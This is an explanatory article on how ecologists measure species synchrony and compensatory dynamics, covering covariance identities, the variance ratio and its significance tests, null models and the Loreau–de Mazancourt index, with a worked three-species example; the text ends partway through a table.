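# Measuring species synchrony and the rarity of compensatory dynamics in nature

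## What it means for species to fluctuate together or to compensate

Species synchrony is the tendency of different species living in one place to rise and fall in numbers together. Compensatory dynamics are the opposite pattern: again and again some species rise as others fall, so that the total varies less than it would if each species went its own way. Both terms describe a community, which in this field means the species that someone has counted together in one place over time, usually members of one group such as birds, rodents or grassland plants. (Ecologists also speak of synchrony when populations of a single species in different places rise and fall together. That is a separate subject.)

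A steady total matters because people often depend on the sum rather than on any one species. *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities* (Picó, Almaraz and Godoy, 2026) names food production among the services at stake. A pasture whose total growth holds up through a drought still feeds cattle, even if half its grasses do badly.

### From counts to covariances

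Studies of synchrony and compensation use community time series, which are tables with a row for each date and a column for each species. One of the best known comes from the desert near Portal, Arizona, where researchers trap rodents every month on 24 fenced plots and identify and weigh each animal, as Diaz and Ernest (2022) describe in *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*. Another comes from a wetland reserve on Arcachon Bay in France, where staff have counted birds for 35 years. *Looking for compensation at multiple scales in a wetland bird community* (Barraquand, Picoche and colleagues, 2022) uses the highest count of each species in each month from that series, with a zero where the staff reported none. Plants are harder to count, so botanists usually weigh them or estimate the share of ground they cover.

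An invented community of three species, counted once a year for five years, is small enough to work through by hand.

| Year | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| 2 | 14 | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | 2 | 21 |
| 5 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 29 |
| Mean | 12 | 8 | 4 | 24 |

Variance measures how widely the counts of one species scatter around their mean. The mean of A is 12, so its deviations over the five years are −2, +2, 0, −4 and +4. Their squares are 4, 4, 0, 16 and 16, which sum to 40, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 10. The divisor is one less than the number of years because the mean is calculated from the same five counts, which makes the deviations from it slightly too small. The same steps give 5 for B and 2.5 for C. Variance is in squared units, so its square root, the standard deviation, is often easier to interpret. It is about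 3.2 animals for A, 2.2 for B and 1.6 for C.

We calculate covariance like variance, except that we multiply one species' deviation from its mean by the other's instead of squaring it. In year 4, A was 4 below its mean and B was 3 above, so the product of their deviations is −12. The five products for A and B are −2, −6, 0, −12 and −4. Their sum is −24, which we divide by 4 to get a covariance of −6. It is negative because A tends to be high when B is low. The covariance is +5 for A and C, and −3 for B and C.

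A covariance of −6 is hard to interpret on its own because covariances grow with the size of the fluctuations. Dividing by the two standard deviations removes that effect and gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and +1. The correlation is −0.85 between A and B, and also between B and C. A and C have a correlation of exactly +1 because C is two less than half of A in every year.

The variance of the total follows from a piece of school algebra. In any year the total's deviation from its own mean is simply the sum of the species' deviations. For two species with deviations a and b, the square of that sum is

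(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

Add this up over the years and divide by 4 as before. The squares turn into the two variances and the product turns into the covariance, counted twice. A third species brings its own square, plus one product with each of the species already there, and the pattern continues for any number of species:

variance of the total = sum of the species' variances + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs.

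For the three species, the variances add up to 17.5 and the covariances to −6 + 5 − 3 = −4, so the variance of the total should be 17.5 + 2 × (−4) = 9.5. Calculating it directly from the last column of the table gives the same result. The total deviates from its mean by −2, 0, 0, −3 and +5, and the squares of these deviations add up to 38, which divided by 4 is 9.5.

Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, based an account of diversity and stability on this identity, and nearly every measure of community synchrony starts from it. Three species have three pairwise covariances, but twenty have 190, so in a species-rich community many weak covariances can together outweigh the variances.

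In this example, A and C rise and fall in perfect step, and their combined total has a variance of 22.5. Adding B, which compensates for them, lowers the variance to 9.5, even though B itself fluctuates a good deal. A species that fluctuated independently of A and C would instead add its own variance to the total. Because the sum of the covariances is a net figure, a community can be compensatory overall even when some of its species are perfectly synchronous, as A and C are here. Gonzalez and Loreau (2009), in *The Causes and Consequences of Compensatory Dynamics in Ecological Communities*, point out that positive and negative covariances between subgroups can cancel completely.

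### Averaging, compensation and replacement

A community's total abundance can be steadier than the abundances of its individual species even if no species compensates for another. If several species fluctuate independently, their good and bad years will seldom coincide, so some of their fluctuations cancel by chance. This effect is called statistical averaging. Doak, Bigger and colleagues (1998), in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology*, argued that it will essentially always make the total steadier as species are added. Tilman calls it the portfolio effect, after the practice of spreading money over many stocks.

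How much steadier the total becomes with more species depends on how a species' variance changes with its abundance. In Tilman's calculation, N equally common, independent species share an average total of m, and a species with mean abundance μ has variance cμ^z, where c and z are constants. Each species then averages m/N, and the N variances add up to c·m^z·N^(1−z). With stability defined as the mean of the total divided by its standard deviation, a community of N species is N^((z−1)/2) times as stable as a community of one. If z is 2, so that the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, four species are twice as stable as one. If z is 1, adding species does not change stability, and if z is below 1, it makes the total less steady. So "essentially always" is a little too strong, at least when new species take their share from a fixed total.

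The three-species community shows both averaging and compensation, and their effects can be separated. If all three species had fluctuated in perfect synchrony, the standard deviation of the total would have been the sum of their standard deviations, 7.0. If they had kept the same variances but had no covariances, it would have been the square root of 17.5, or 4.2. It is actually the square root of 9.5, or 3.1. The fall from 7.0 to 4.2 is due to statistical averaging, and the further fall to 3.1 is due to negative covariance. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics*, also use a hypothetical community without covariances to separate the two effects. They object that ecologists sometimes treat "asynchrony" and "compensatory dynamics" as synonyms, since species that fluctuate independently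 are asynchronous but do not compensate.

Averaging occurs whenever species are less than perfectly correlated, even if they are not independent, so a community whose species mostly rise and fall together can still have a total that is steadier than most of its members. Picó and colleagues add that the total can also be steady without averaging or compensation if a single dominant species is itself stable.

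The word "compensation" has an older meaning that causes much confusion. In the 1960s and 1970s, ecologists working on islands noticed that an island with fewer species than the mainland could still hold about the same total density of animals, because the species present had become more common. They called this density compensation, and it can be a single, lasting change in response to missing species. Gonzalez and Loreau therefore use "compensation" for the adjustment of a whole community to a lasting change, such as a warmer climate or the loss of a species. They use "compensatory dynamics" for repeated phases of growth and decline in response to an environment that keeps fluctuating.

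Either can occur without the other. A community may permanently lose a species and never recover its former total, even though some of the remaining species still increase as others decrease from year to year. Or new species may fully make up for the loss, but then increase and decrease at the same time as the rest of the community.

Portal offers the clearest case of replacement, though it was partial and temporary. Since 1977 researchers have kept kangaroo rats, the largest and competitively dominant rodents there, off some of the plots with gates too small for them. Diaz and Ernest estimated how much of the energy that kangaroo rats would have used went to other seed-eating rodents instead. They took the extra energy that small seed-eaters used on plots without kangaroo rats, compared with open plots, and divided it by the energy that kangaroo rats used on the open plots. Between 1988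 and 1997 the share was 18%. Then a pocket mouse of roughly similar size, *Chaetodipus baileyi*, colonised the site, and from 1997 to 2010 the share was 58%. After 2010 the pocket mouse became scarce, no other species took its place, and the share dropped to 28%.

A replacement like this can produce the same covariances as compensatory dynamics, because covariance ignores the order of the years. If the years in the invented data are reordered as 4, 1, 3, 2, 5, species A climbs steadily from 8 to 16 while B declines from 11 to 7, with a dip to 5 on the way. One species now appears to replace the other, yet every variance and covariance is the same as before. Picó and colleagues warn that in real data, opposite long-term trends can produce a negative covariance whatever the species do from year to year. The distinction between replacement and compensation also depends on the length of the record.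 Gonzalez and Loreau note that what looks like a single replacement over a decade may turn out, over a century, to be one swing of a longer fluctuation.

### Why ecologists expected compensation

If several species live on the same limited resource, such as seeds, a good year for one should leave less for the rest. Tilman therefore expected many of the covariances among competitors to be negative. Houlahan, Currie and colleagues (2007) tested this expectation in *Compensatory dynamics are rare in natural ecological communities*. They reasoned that if competition drives year-to-year changes in abundance, species should covary negatively on average, but they found mostly positive covariance in the 41 communities they examined.

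The expectation of compensation is strongest under the zero-sum assumption, which holds that the number of individuals in a community stays constant. Stephen Hubbell made this assumption part of neutral theory, an influential account of communities in which individuals of all species have the same chances of birth and death. The reasoning, set out in *Zero Sum, the Niche, and Metacommunities* (Ernest, Brown and colleagues, 2008), is that some resource limits the whole community and so caps the number of individuals. Space can also set this cap, for instance where a new plant can establish only when a gap opens.

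Under this assumption negative covariance is a matter of arithmetic. A constant total has a variance of zero, so the identity becomes

sum of the covariances = −½ × sum of the variances.

If the total is fixed, the covariances in any community whose species fluctuate must have a negative sum, and hence a negative average. For species with the variances of A, B and C, the three covariances would have to add up to −8.75, rather than the −4 in the table. Barraquand and colleagues write that negative covariation then emerges "by design". Observing it in such a community is therefore not evidence of any particular kind of interaction between the species, beyond whatever holds the total fixed.

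However, the average correlation cannot be very negative in a large community. If two species have a constant total, one falls by exactly as much as the other rises, and their correlation is −1. Three species cannot all be perfectly opposed to one another. If B moves against A, and C moves against B, then C tends to move with A, as in the invented data. For n species that all have the same correlation with each other, Picó and colleagues give a lower limit of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three species, −0.11 for ten and −0.02 for fifty. Particular pairs can still be strongly opposed, but in a community of fifty species the average correlation will be close to zero even when compensation is perfect.

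Species can compensate in energy use without compensating in numbers. A fixed supply of seeds can support different numbers of rodents, because a large rodent eats more than a small one. At Portal, the average weight of a rodent fell from about 80 grams to 30 over the course of the study, and the number of rodents almost doubled. Ernest and colleagues estimated each animal's energy use from its body weight, then tested the covariances in both energy use and number of individuals. The covariances in energy use were negative on balance, as a zero-sum community requires, but those in number of individuals were positive, so counts alone would have suggested that the community was synchronous.

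Most natural communities are probably not close to zero-sum, however the total is measured, because the resource itself rises and falls. When the total can vary, the link between competition and negative covariance weakens, and Barraquand and colleagues cite models in which stronger competition makes species more synchronous. Gonzalez and Loreau object to equating compensatory dynamics with negative covariance. Two plants may respond to temperature in opposite ways, but if a drought reduces both, their numbers can still covary positively. Zhao and colleagues use the term for the negative covariances themselves. Anyone with a table of counts can check for compensation in this narrower sense, but a positive covariance leaves open whether the species also responded to some conditions in opposite ways.

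## The variance ratio and how it is tested against chance

The variance ratio, or VR, is the variance of a community's total divided by the sum of its species' variances. In the three-species example the total has a variance of 9.5 and the species' variances add up to 17.5, so VR is 9.5/17.5, or 0.54. Writing the numerator out with the identity for the variance of a total gives

VR = 1 + 2 × (sum of the covariances of all pairs) / (sum of the species' variances).

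VR is therefore 1 if the covariances sum to zero, below 1 if their sum is negative, and above 1 if it is positive.

According to the documentation for tsvr, a software package on R-universe, the original version of the ratio comes from a 1975 paper by C. H. Peterson on the bottom-dwelling animals of two lagoons. In 1984 Schluter published a statistical test for it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A new variance ratio metric to detect the timescale of compensatory dynamics*, cite both papers for the ratio and attribute its wide appeal to its simplicity. They write it as φ, which other ecologists use for a different measure, the Loreau–de Mazancourt index.

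The tsvr package comes with data from one square metre of grassland at Jasper Ridge in California, where botanists estimated the cover of 26 kinds of plant every year from 1983 to 2010. VR for this plot is 0.46. The standard deviation of total cover was 22% of its mean, and would have been 32% if the covariances had summed to zero.

### The range of possible values

VR cannot be negative, because variances are not, and it is 0 only if the total never changes. Its upper limit differs from one community to another. The total varies most when all species are perfectly correlated, and its standard deviation is then the sum of theirs. So

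highest possible VR = (sum of the standard deviations)² / (sum of the variances).

For A, B and C this comes to 48.7/17.5, or 2.78. If n species all have the same variance, the limit is n, so VR can reach 20 in a community of twenty such species but only 2 in a community of two.

The variance ratio (VR) is hard to compare between communities with different numbers of species. When all n species have equal variances, VR is 1 + (n − 1) × the average correlation between pairs. An average correlation of 0.1 therefore gives a VR of 1.2 with three species and 2.9 with twenty, even though the average pair is equally synchronous in both communities. The Loreau–de Mazancourt index divides VR by its upper limit, so it runs from 0 to 1 in every community, but it also depends on the number of species. In this example it is 0.40 with three species and 0.145 with twenty.

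The scale is also lopsided, because all degrees of compensation lie between 0 and 1, while synchrony can raise VR far above 1. If one community has a VR of 0.2 and another a VR of 5, both differ from 1 by a factor of five, in opposite directions, but their average is 2.6, which would suggest synchrony.

### Schluter's test

Even if species fluctuate independently, VR will rarely be exactly 1. Over a few years, some will happen to rise together and others to move in opposite directions, so their covariances will not sum to exactly zero. A VR of 0.54 is evidence of compensation only if independent species would seldom produce a value that low.

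Schluter's test multiplies VR by the number of samples, N, to give a statistic called W. For the five years of invented data, W is 5 × 0.54, or 2.7. Multiplying by N makes W a sum with one term per year. Each term is the squared deviation of that year's total divided by the variance that the total would have without covariances. In the example, the squared deviations add up to 38, as before. The species' variances sum to 14 if we calculate them by dividing by 5 instead of 4, which leaves VR unchanged because the divisor cancels. Dividing 38 by 14 gives 2.7 again. If the species are independent, each term should be about 1 on average, so W should be close to N.

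The chi-square distribution is used to judge how far W can differ from N by chance. It describes the sum of the squares of independent, normally distributed values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and its degrees of freedom are the number of squares in the sum. *The ecological niche characteristics and interspecific associations of plant species*, a study of alpine meadow on the Tibetan Plateau, and the manual for *sp.assoc*, a software routine for the same test, both use N degrees of freedom. The meadow study treats species as unassociated if W lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the distribution.

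With five degrees of freedom those points are 1.1 and 11.1, so a W of 2.7 is well within the range of chance. (The mean of the total is calculated from the same five years, which is a reason to use 4 instead of 5 throughout. W is then 2.2 and the limits are 0.7 and 9.5, so the conclusion is the same.) Dividing the limits by 5 shows that, with only five years of data, any VR between 0.23 and 2.21 is compatible with independence. The range narrows as the record gets longer, but a VR of 0.54 would become significant only after about 21 years.

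Ecologists also apply the test to plots in space, often recording only whether each species is present. The total is then the number of species in a plot. *Niche, Interspecific Associations, and Community Stability of Dominant Woody Plants* applied the test this way to birch forest in southeastern Tibet. With 48 plots, the limits for W are 33.1 and 65.2. The trees had a VR of 1.85 and a W of 89.0, so they occurred together more often than expected by chance. The shrubs had a VR of 1.27, but their W of 60.9 was within the limits.

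For the 28 years at Jasper Ridge, W is 12.8, below the lower limit of 16.9, so by this test the plants compensated significantly. But the chi-square distribution applies only if the terms in the sum are independent, so a high total in one year must not make a high total more likely in the next. Plots far enough apart may meet that condition, but successive years in the same square metre of grassland often will not, because some plants survive from one year to the next and others grow from seed that last year's plants dropped.

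### Shuffling the years

Another way to estimate what chance would produce is to use a null model, which simulates the data without the effect being tested. Ulrich and Gotelli (2010), in *Null model analysis of species associations using abundance data*, describe such models as a test of whether a pattern is likely in the absence of a particular mechanism. Here the null model has to remove any connection between the species while leaving everything else about them unchanged.

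The simplest method is to shuffle the yearly counts of species A, B and C separately and recalculate VR from the shuffled table. Each species keeps its mean and variance, but high counts of A now fall in the same years as low counts of B only by chance. The analyst repeats this a thousand or more times and calculates the share of shuffled tables with a VR at least as low as the real one. If that share is under, say, 5%, the analyst concludes that the species compensate.

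There are 14,400 ways to line up the counts of three species over five years. Across all of them, VR averages exactly 1, with a standard deviation of 0.53. The observed value of 0.54 is less than one standard deviation below that average, so shuffling leads to the same conclusion as Schluter's test. Unlike Schluter's test, shuffling does not require normally distributed counts, which matters for species that are absent in most years and abundant in a few.

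However, shuffling also destroys the order of each species' own counts. Many populations show persistence, or positive autocorrelation, meaning that years with high numbers tend to follow each other. A tree alive this year will probably be alive next year, and a large generation of fish can raise the stock for a decade. Shuffling turns a slow rise and fall over twenty years into a jagged series in which each year's count is unrelated to the last.

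Slowly changing series can easily appear related by chance. Suppose two unrelated species each make one long swing in abundance during a twenty-year study. If one happens to rise while the other falls, their counts will be strongly negatively correlated. Although there are twenty years of data, each species makes only about one swing, so the correlation is little better evidence than a single coincidence. In the shuffled tables, each year is a separate chance for the species to vary together or in opposite directions, so the VRs stay close to 1. Compared with these, the real VR looks extreme even though slow swings in unrelated species could easily produce it.

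Suppose, for example, that each species' deviation from its mean is 0.7 times its deviation the year before, plus a random change. In long records of independent species, this persistence makes the standard deviation of chance correlations about 1.7 times as large. A shuffling test that should find compensation by mistake in 5% of communities would then find it in about 17%, and would find synchrony by mistake about as often. Gonzalez and Loreau call shuffling a biased null model and warn that it can falsely detect compensatory dynamics when persistence is moderate or strong.

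The same problem arises in space. Species often grow in patches, so neighbouring plots tend to be alike, as neighbouring years do. Roxburgh and Chesson, in *A new method for detecting species associations with spatially autocorrelated data*, point out that standard tests can then wrongly reject the hypothesis that species are unassociated, and they propose a test that accounts for each species' patchiness.

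### Null models that keep persistence

The test requires artificial communities in which each species changes as slowly or as quickly as it really does, but independently of the others. Two methods come close to producing them.

A cyclic shift keeps each species' counts in order but starts them at a random year and moves the earlier counts to the end. If the shift for species B begins at year 3, its counts of 9, 5, 8, 11, 7 become 8, 11, 7, 9, 5. Every count still follows the same count as in the original data, except where the old end joins the old beginning. The *Variance Ratio* routine in the codyn software package uses this null model and chooses a different random starting point for each species.

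The three-species community is small enough to test every alignment. With A held in place, B and C can each start at any of five points, which makes 25 alignments. VR is 0.54 or lower in 8 of them, including the real one, so the value is again unremarkable. The number of alignments also limits what the method can show. Two species and ten years give only ten alignments, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in ten. Each additional species multiplies the number of alignments by the number of years, so adding species soon removes this limit.

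Phase randomisation, which Gonzalez and Loreau call phase scrambling, starts from the fact that any series of evenly spaced measurements can be written as its mean plus a set of regular waves. One wave completes a single cycle over the record, another completes two, and so on. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its height, and a phase, which determines when its peaks occur. Together, the amplitudes determine the variance of the series and its persistence, so a species that changes slowly has large slow waves and small fast ones. The method keeps every amplitude, replaces the phases with random ones, and adds the waves up again to produce a new series that fluctuates as strongly and as slowly as the original but peaks at different times. Each species gets its own random phases, which removes any relationship between them. As with shuffling, the analyst repeats this many times and compares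 the real VR with the artificial ones.

Phase randomisation adds up waves with random phases, which tends to produce values with a bell-shaped distribution. A species that is nearly always rare but occasionally explodes in number therefore becomes one that fluctuates evenly, sometimes with negative counts. Cyclic shifts avoid this because they use the real counts. Both methods work poorly when a species has a lasting trend. If a species declines steadily for thirty years, a cyclic shift places its lowest counts directly before its highest, creating a sudden recovery that never happened. Phase randomisation also treats the record as if its end led back to its beginning.

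The choice of null model can decide the result. Gonzalez and Loreau cite a 2007 analysis in which Solow and Duplisea applied a phase-scrambling test to the biomass of fish stocks on Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England. Had they ignored persistence, they would have wrongly concluded that the stocks compensated significantly. This error is likely with fish stocks because much of the biomass in any year consists of fish that were already there the year before. One case doesn't show how often published findings of compensation have the same fault, but it is a reason to recheck significant results from shuffling tests when the species are long-lived.

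A non-significant result can also be misleading. When species change slowly, the VRs of artificial communities made by either method vary widely, so real compensation is hard to detect unless it is very strong or the record is very long. Ulrich and Gotelli note that ecologists seldom calculate a test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real effect, perhaps because they would have to say how large an effect they are looking for.

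They also show how to check a null model before trusting it. In their study of abundances across sites, they first applied 14 null models to artificial tables with no associations between species, and discarded those that produced false positives too often. They then added pairs of species that avoided each other or occurred together, and recorded which of the remaining models could detect them. An ecologist could check a test of VR in the same way by simulating independent species with realistic persistence and counting how often the test falsely detects compensation.

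All of these tests use independence between species as the baseline. Gonzalez and Loreau doubt that this baseline is biologically appropriate, but their objection concerns what causes fluctuations rather than how to calculate a reference distribution.

### Abundant species and cancelling covariances

Even a carefully tested VR can describe most species in a community poorly. Variance is in squared units, so abundant species influence it far more than rare ones. A bird species that averages 1,000 individuals with a standard deviation of 300 has a variance of 90,000. Another that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3 fluctuates just as strongly relative to its mean, but its variance is 9. The common species therefore counts as much in the denominator of VR as 10,000 of the rare ones.

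Suppose a community contains two of these common birds, with a correlation of −0.8 between them, and eighteen of the rare ones, which are perfectly correlated with each other and unrelated to the common two. Its VR is 0.22, which indicates strong compensation. Yet 153 of the 190 species pairs are perfectly synchronous, and only one pair compensates.

If a single species dominates, VR is close to 1 almost regardless of what the others do. For example, if one species has a standard deviation of 10 and two others each have a standard deviation of 1, VR can only range from 0.63 to 1.41. It cannot fall lower because the two small species cannot offset all the fluctuations of the large one. A VR near 1 in such a community is therefore not evidence that its species are independent.

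This weighting is appropriate for studying why the total is steady, since the species that make up most of the total should count most, but not for studying how species typically relate to one another. Rescaling every species to the same variance before calculating VR makes rare and common species count equally. However, the sum of the rescaled species is no longer the community's total abundance, so VR no longer measures how much that total varies. The tsvr documentation therefore advises against rescaling unless a VR calculated afterwards would make sense for the question being studied.

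Positive and negative covariances can also cancel out, which is a separate problem because it can happen even if all species are equally abundant. In the invented community, VR is 0.2 for A and B, 0.2 for B and C, and 1.8 for A and C, the highest value possible for that pair. The VR of the whole community, 0.54, is not close to any of these. If B fluctuated only five-ninths as widely, but in the same years and directions, the covariance would be +5 for A and C, and −3.3 and −1.7 for the two pairs that include B. These sum to zero, so VR would be exactly 1, as if the species were independent, even though every pair would be strongly correlated, either positively or negatively.

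Opposite relationships can also cancel between slow and fast fluctuations of the same species, which is why Zhao and colleagues split VR by timescale. In a large community, a few strong relationships may make little difference to the sum. Ulrich and Gotelli describe a similar problem, known as the dilution effect, as an early criticism of null models. A table with a few strongly interacting pairs may look random because so many other pairs do not interact.

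### Pooled groups in acidified lakes

Experiments on whole lakes show how much the variance ratio (VR) can depend on which species the ecologist adds together. Researchers acidified one basin of Little Rock Lake in Wisconsin and left another as a reference. Frost and colleagues (1995) and Fischer and colleagues, in *Compensatory dynamics in zooplankton community responses to acidification* (2001), used VR to study the lake's zooplankton, the small animals that drift in open water.

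According to Gonzalez and Loreau's review, the two studies found neither compensation nor synchrony in the zooplankton as a whole. But Fischer and colleagues also calculated VR within functional groups, defined as species that use similar resources and are vulnerable to the same predators. Two groups compensated significantly as the water became more acidic: plant-eating copepods and medium-sized plant-eating cladocerans (the group that includes water fleas). Other groups were independent or synchronous. Some pairs of species within the copepods and cladocerans were positively correlated in the reference basin but negatively correlated when the pH dropped.

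To find out why the groups differed, Fischer and colleagues fitted autoregressive models, which predict abundances at one sampling date from those at the previous date. The groups that compensated contained both acid-sensitive and acid-tolerant species, which competed with each other. When the sensitive species declined, the tolerant ones could use the resources they left. Groups with only sensitive or only tolerant species fluctuated more independently or synchronously. Pooling all the zooplankton combined these different responses into a single number.

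A second experiment, on Lake 302S in Canada, also suggests that pooling groups can be misleading, although the groups with low VRs were different. Gonzalez and Loreau report that Vinebrooke and colleagues found VRs below 1 for phytoplankton and rotifers (microscopic animals) as the lake became more acidic. In a neighbouring reference lake, the same groups had VRs above 1. Cladocerans, copepods and fish lost species and total biomass in the acidified lake, and their VRs were about 1. Vinebrooke and colleagues suggested that groups with many fast-growing, widely dispersing species can better compensate for losses.

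The evidence of compensation in both lakes shares the weakness of the shuffling test, because Gonzalez and Loreau say that Fischer and Vinebrooke, with their colleagues, used this test to judge significance. Acidification is a lasting change, so sensitive species tend to stay scarce once they have declined, and tolerant species tend to stay common. Shuffling removes this persistence. The persistence also makes it difficult to tell repeated compensation from a single replacement. The autoregressive models from Little Rock Lake are stronger evidence in this respect, because they account for each species' earlier abundance when estimating how the species affected one another.

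## The Loreau–de Mazancourt index and measures of average correlation

The highest possible value of the variance ratio (VR) differs from one community to the next. In 2008 Michel Loreau and Claire de Mazancourt proposed an index with a fixed upper limit, in a paper that also modelled neutral communities. Their index, φ, is the variance of the community total divided by the square of the summed species standard deviations:

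φ = variance of the total / (sum of the species' standard deviations)².

Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, consider it a major advantage that the index's scale is the same for any number of species. The index runs from 0, when the species' total never changes, to 1, when all species rise and fall in perfect synchrony.

The denominator is the largest variance that the total could have if each species kept its own variance. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the covariance of two species cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. With every covariance at this maximum, the identity for the variance of a total becomes, for three species with standard deviations a, b and c,

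a² + b² + c² + 2ab + 2ac + 2bc = (a + b + c)².

Under perfect synchrony, the invented community's total would have a variance of 17.5 + 2 × (7.07 + 5 + 3.54), or 48.7. Its actual variance is 9.5, so φ is 9.5/48.7, or 0.195.

Calculating φ requires the standard deviations of the species and of their total, but no pairwise covariances. Thibaut, Connolly and He (2012), in *Understanding diversity–stability relationships*, see another advantage in how φ weights pairs of species. Pairs that fluctuate strongly count more because they affect the total more, whereas an average correlation counts all pairs equally. Two communities with the same average correlation can therefore differ considerably in φ.

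φ cannot reach the lower end of its scale if one species dominates. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, its minimum is 64/144, or 0.44.

### Why independent species do not score 0.5

On a scale from 0 to 1, it is tempting to read 0.5 as the value for independent species, with compensation below it and synchrony above. This is wrong for most communities. Multiplying and dividing φ by the sum of the species' variances gives

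φ = VR × (sum of the variances) / (sum of the standard deviations)².

For A, B and C, the two factors are 0.543 and 0.359. When the covariances sum to zero, VR is 1 and φ equals the second factor. If the species in this community were independent, φ would therefore be 0.359, which is higher than its actual value of 0.195.

If S species have the same variance σ², their variances sum to Sσ² and the square of their summed standard deviations is S²σ². The benchmark for independence is then 1/S, which is 0.5 for two species, 0.1 for ten and 0.02 for fifty. A φ of 0.3 would indicate compensation in a community of two such species but strong synchrony in a community of fifty. Unequal variances raise the benchmark, though only slightly in the invented community, from 0.333 to 0.359.

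The number of species matters even if they are not independent. When all variances are equal and the average correlation between pairs is ρ,

φ = (1 + (S − 1)ρ) / S.

If ρ stays the same as species are added, φ falls towards ρ. Loreau and de Mazancourt derive this formula for the synchrony of species' responses to the environment, and note that synchrony falls with the number of species even when the responses are positively correlated, unless the correlation is perfect. φ should therefore be lower in species-rich communities than in species-poor ones, even if no pair of species is less synchronous.

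Zhao and colleagues separate this arithmetic from compensation by splitting their measure of asynchrony, 1/√φ, which is 2.26 for A, B and C, into two factors. The statistical-averaging effect is the total's standard deviation under perfect synchrony (7.0) divided by its standard deviation without covariances (4.2), or 1.67. The compensatory effect is 1/√VR, or 1.36. The averaging effect is strongest when all species have the same variance. It then equals √S, or 1.73 for three species.

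Another remedy is to compare φ with its values in simulated communities instead of with a fixed number. *Community Synchrony in Aquatic Macroinvertebrates Is Unrelated to Environmental Variability*, a study of small freshwater animals, compares each site's φ with the values from 999 randomised versions of the site's data. If the randomisation leaves each species' variance unchanged, as shuffling and cyclic shifts do, the denominators of φ and VR are the same in every simulated community. The two indices then differ only by a constant factor, so the test gives the same p-value for both. Testing φ in this way also has all the difficulties with persistent populations that affect tests of VR.

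### From the variability of species to the variability of the total

Much of the appeal of φ comes from an identity that links the steadiness of a community to that of its members. The coefficient of variation, or CV, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 26% for A, 28% for B and 40% for C. If each species' CV is weighted by its share of total abundance, the means cancel:

weighted mean CV = sum of (species mean / total mean) × (species standard deviation / species mean) = (sum of the standard deviations) / (total mean).

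The square root of φ is the standard deviation of the total divided by the sum of the species' standard deviations. Multiplying it by the weighted mean CV removes that sum and leaves the CV of the total:

CV of the total = √φ × weighted mean CV of the species.

In the invented community, the weighted mean CV is 7.0/24, or 29%, and √φ is 0.44. Their product is 12.8%, which matches the total's CV calculated directly as 3.08/24. Thibaut and colleagues stress that this relationship requires few assumptions, since species can differ in abundance and variance and can be correlated in any way. Because φ cannot exceed 1, the total's CV can never exceed the weighted mean CV of the species.

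A low φ does not guarantee a steady total. If a change in a community halves √φ but doubles the CV of every species, the total is just as variable as before. An ecologist who reports only φ would wrongly conclude that the community had become more stable.

The identity also makes φ awkward as an explanation of stability. Blüthgen, Simons and colleagues (2016), in *Land use imperils plant and animal community stability through changes in asynchrony*, object that φ is not independent of community stability, since its numerator is the variance of the total. Some of the relationship between φ and the CV of the total across sites therefore follows from how φ is defined. This is a bigger problem when φ is treated as a separate cause of the total's variability than when it is used to partition that variability.

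### Synchrony of growth rates

If a fire halves the cover of a slow-growing grass, its low cover may affect φ for a decade, whatever the weather or its competitors do to it each year. Tredennick, de Mazancourt and colleagues (2017), in *Environmental responses, not species interactions, determine synchrony of dominant species*, therefore prefer to measure the synchrony of per-capita growth rates when they study what drives fluctuations. The growth rate of a species with abundance N is

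r(t) = ln N(t + 1) − ln N(t),

where ln is the natural logarithm. To get the growth-rate version of φ, they replace each species' abundances with its growth rates and calculate the index as before. The numerator is the variance of the summed growth rates, and the denominator is the square of their summed standard deviations. Growth rates are closer to a species' immediate response to the weather and its neighbours, and carry less of the legacy of past disturbances and chance changes.

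Unlike the ordinary index, this version depends on the order of the years. It is 0.23 for the invented community in its original order. Reordering the years as 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 makes A climb steadily while B mostly declines, and raises the index to 0.44, although φ for abundances stays at 0.195. A species that climbs steadily has nearly constant growth rates, so A and C now contribute little variation and B contributes most of it. These uneven variances raise the benchmark for independence from 0.35 to 0.56 and account for much of the apparent jump in synchrony. The growth rates are on balance compensatory in both orders.

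Growth rates also make it easier to compare data with theory. Tredennick and colleagues model a community in which chance births and deaths are the only source of fluctuation, and species do not interact and are otherwise alike. The growth rate of a rare species then varies more than that of a common one, because a few deaths matter more in a small population. If p is a species' share of the community, the expected value is

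φ = sum of (1/p) / (sum of 1/√p)².

For equally common species, this is again 1/S. For species with the shares of A, B and C (one half, one third and one sixth), it is 0.35.

Growth rates, however, do not reflect abundance. An increase from 2 plants to 3 counts as much as one from 1,000 to 1,500, so the growth-rate version does not measure how steady the total is, and the identity for the CV of the total does not apply to it. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, which makes it difficult to include species that are often absent. Tredennick and colleagues accept that the synchrony of abundances ultimately determines the stability of total biomass. They repeated their analysis with abundances and reached the same overall conclusions.

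### The average correlation with the rest of the community

In *Species Richness and the Temporal Stability of Biomass Production*, Gross, Cardinale and colleagues (2014) wanted an index that would be zero for independent species in every community. They were reanalysing 27 experiments on grassland plants and algae to find out whether species were more synchronous when they grew together than when the same species grew alone in separate plots or jars. The richest mixture in each experiment had between 3 and 60 species.

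None of the existing measures suited this comparison. The average correlation between pairs has a lower limit that depends on the number of species. The sum of the covariances depends on both the number of species and the units of measurement, and φ lacks a fixed benchmark for independence. The new index, η, is the average correlation between each species and the sum of all the others:

η = (1/n) × sum over all species of corr(species i, total of the other species).

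For species A, the counts of the other species add up to 12, 10, 12, 13 and 13 over the five years. The correlation between these sums and the counts of A is −0.26. The same calculation for B and C completes the table.

| Species | Sum of the others | Correlation | Share of total abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B + C | −0.26 | 1/2 |
| B | A + C | −0.85 | 1/3 |
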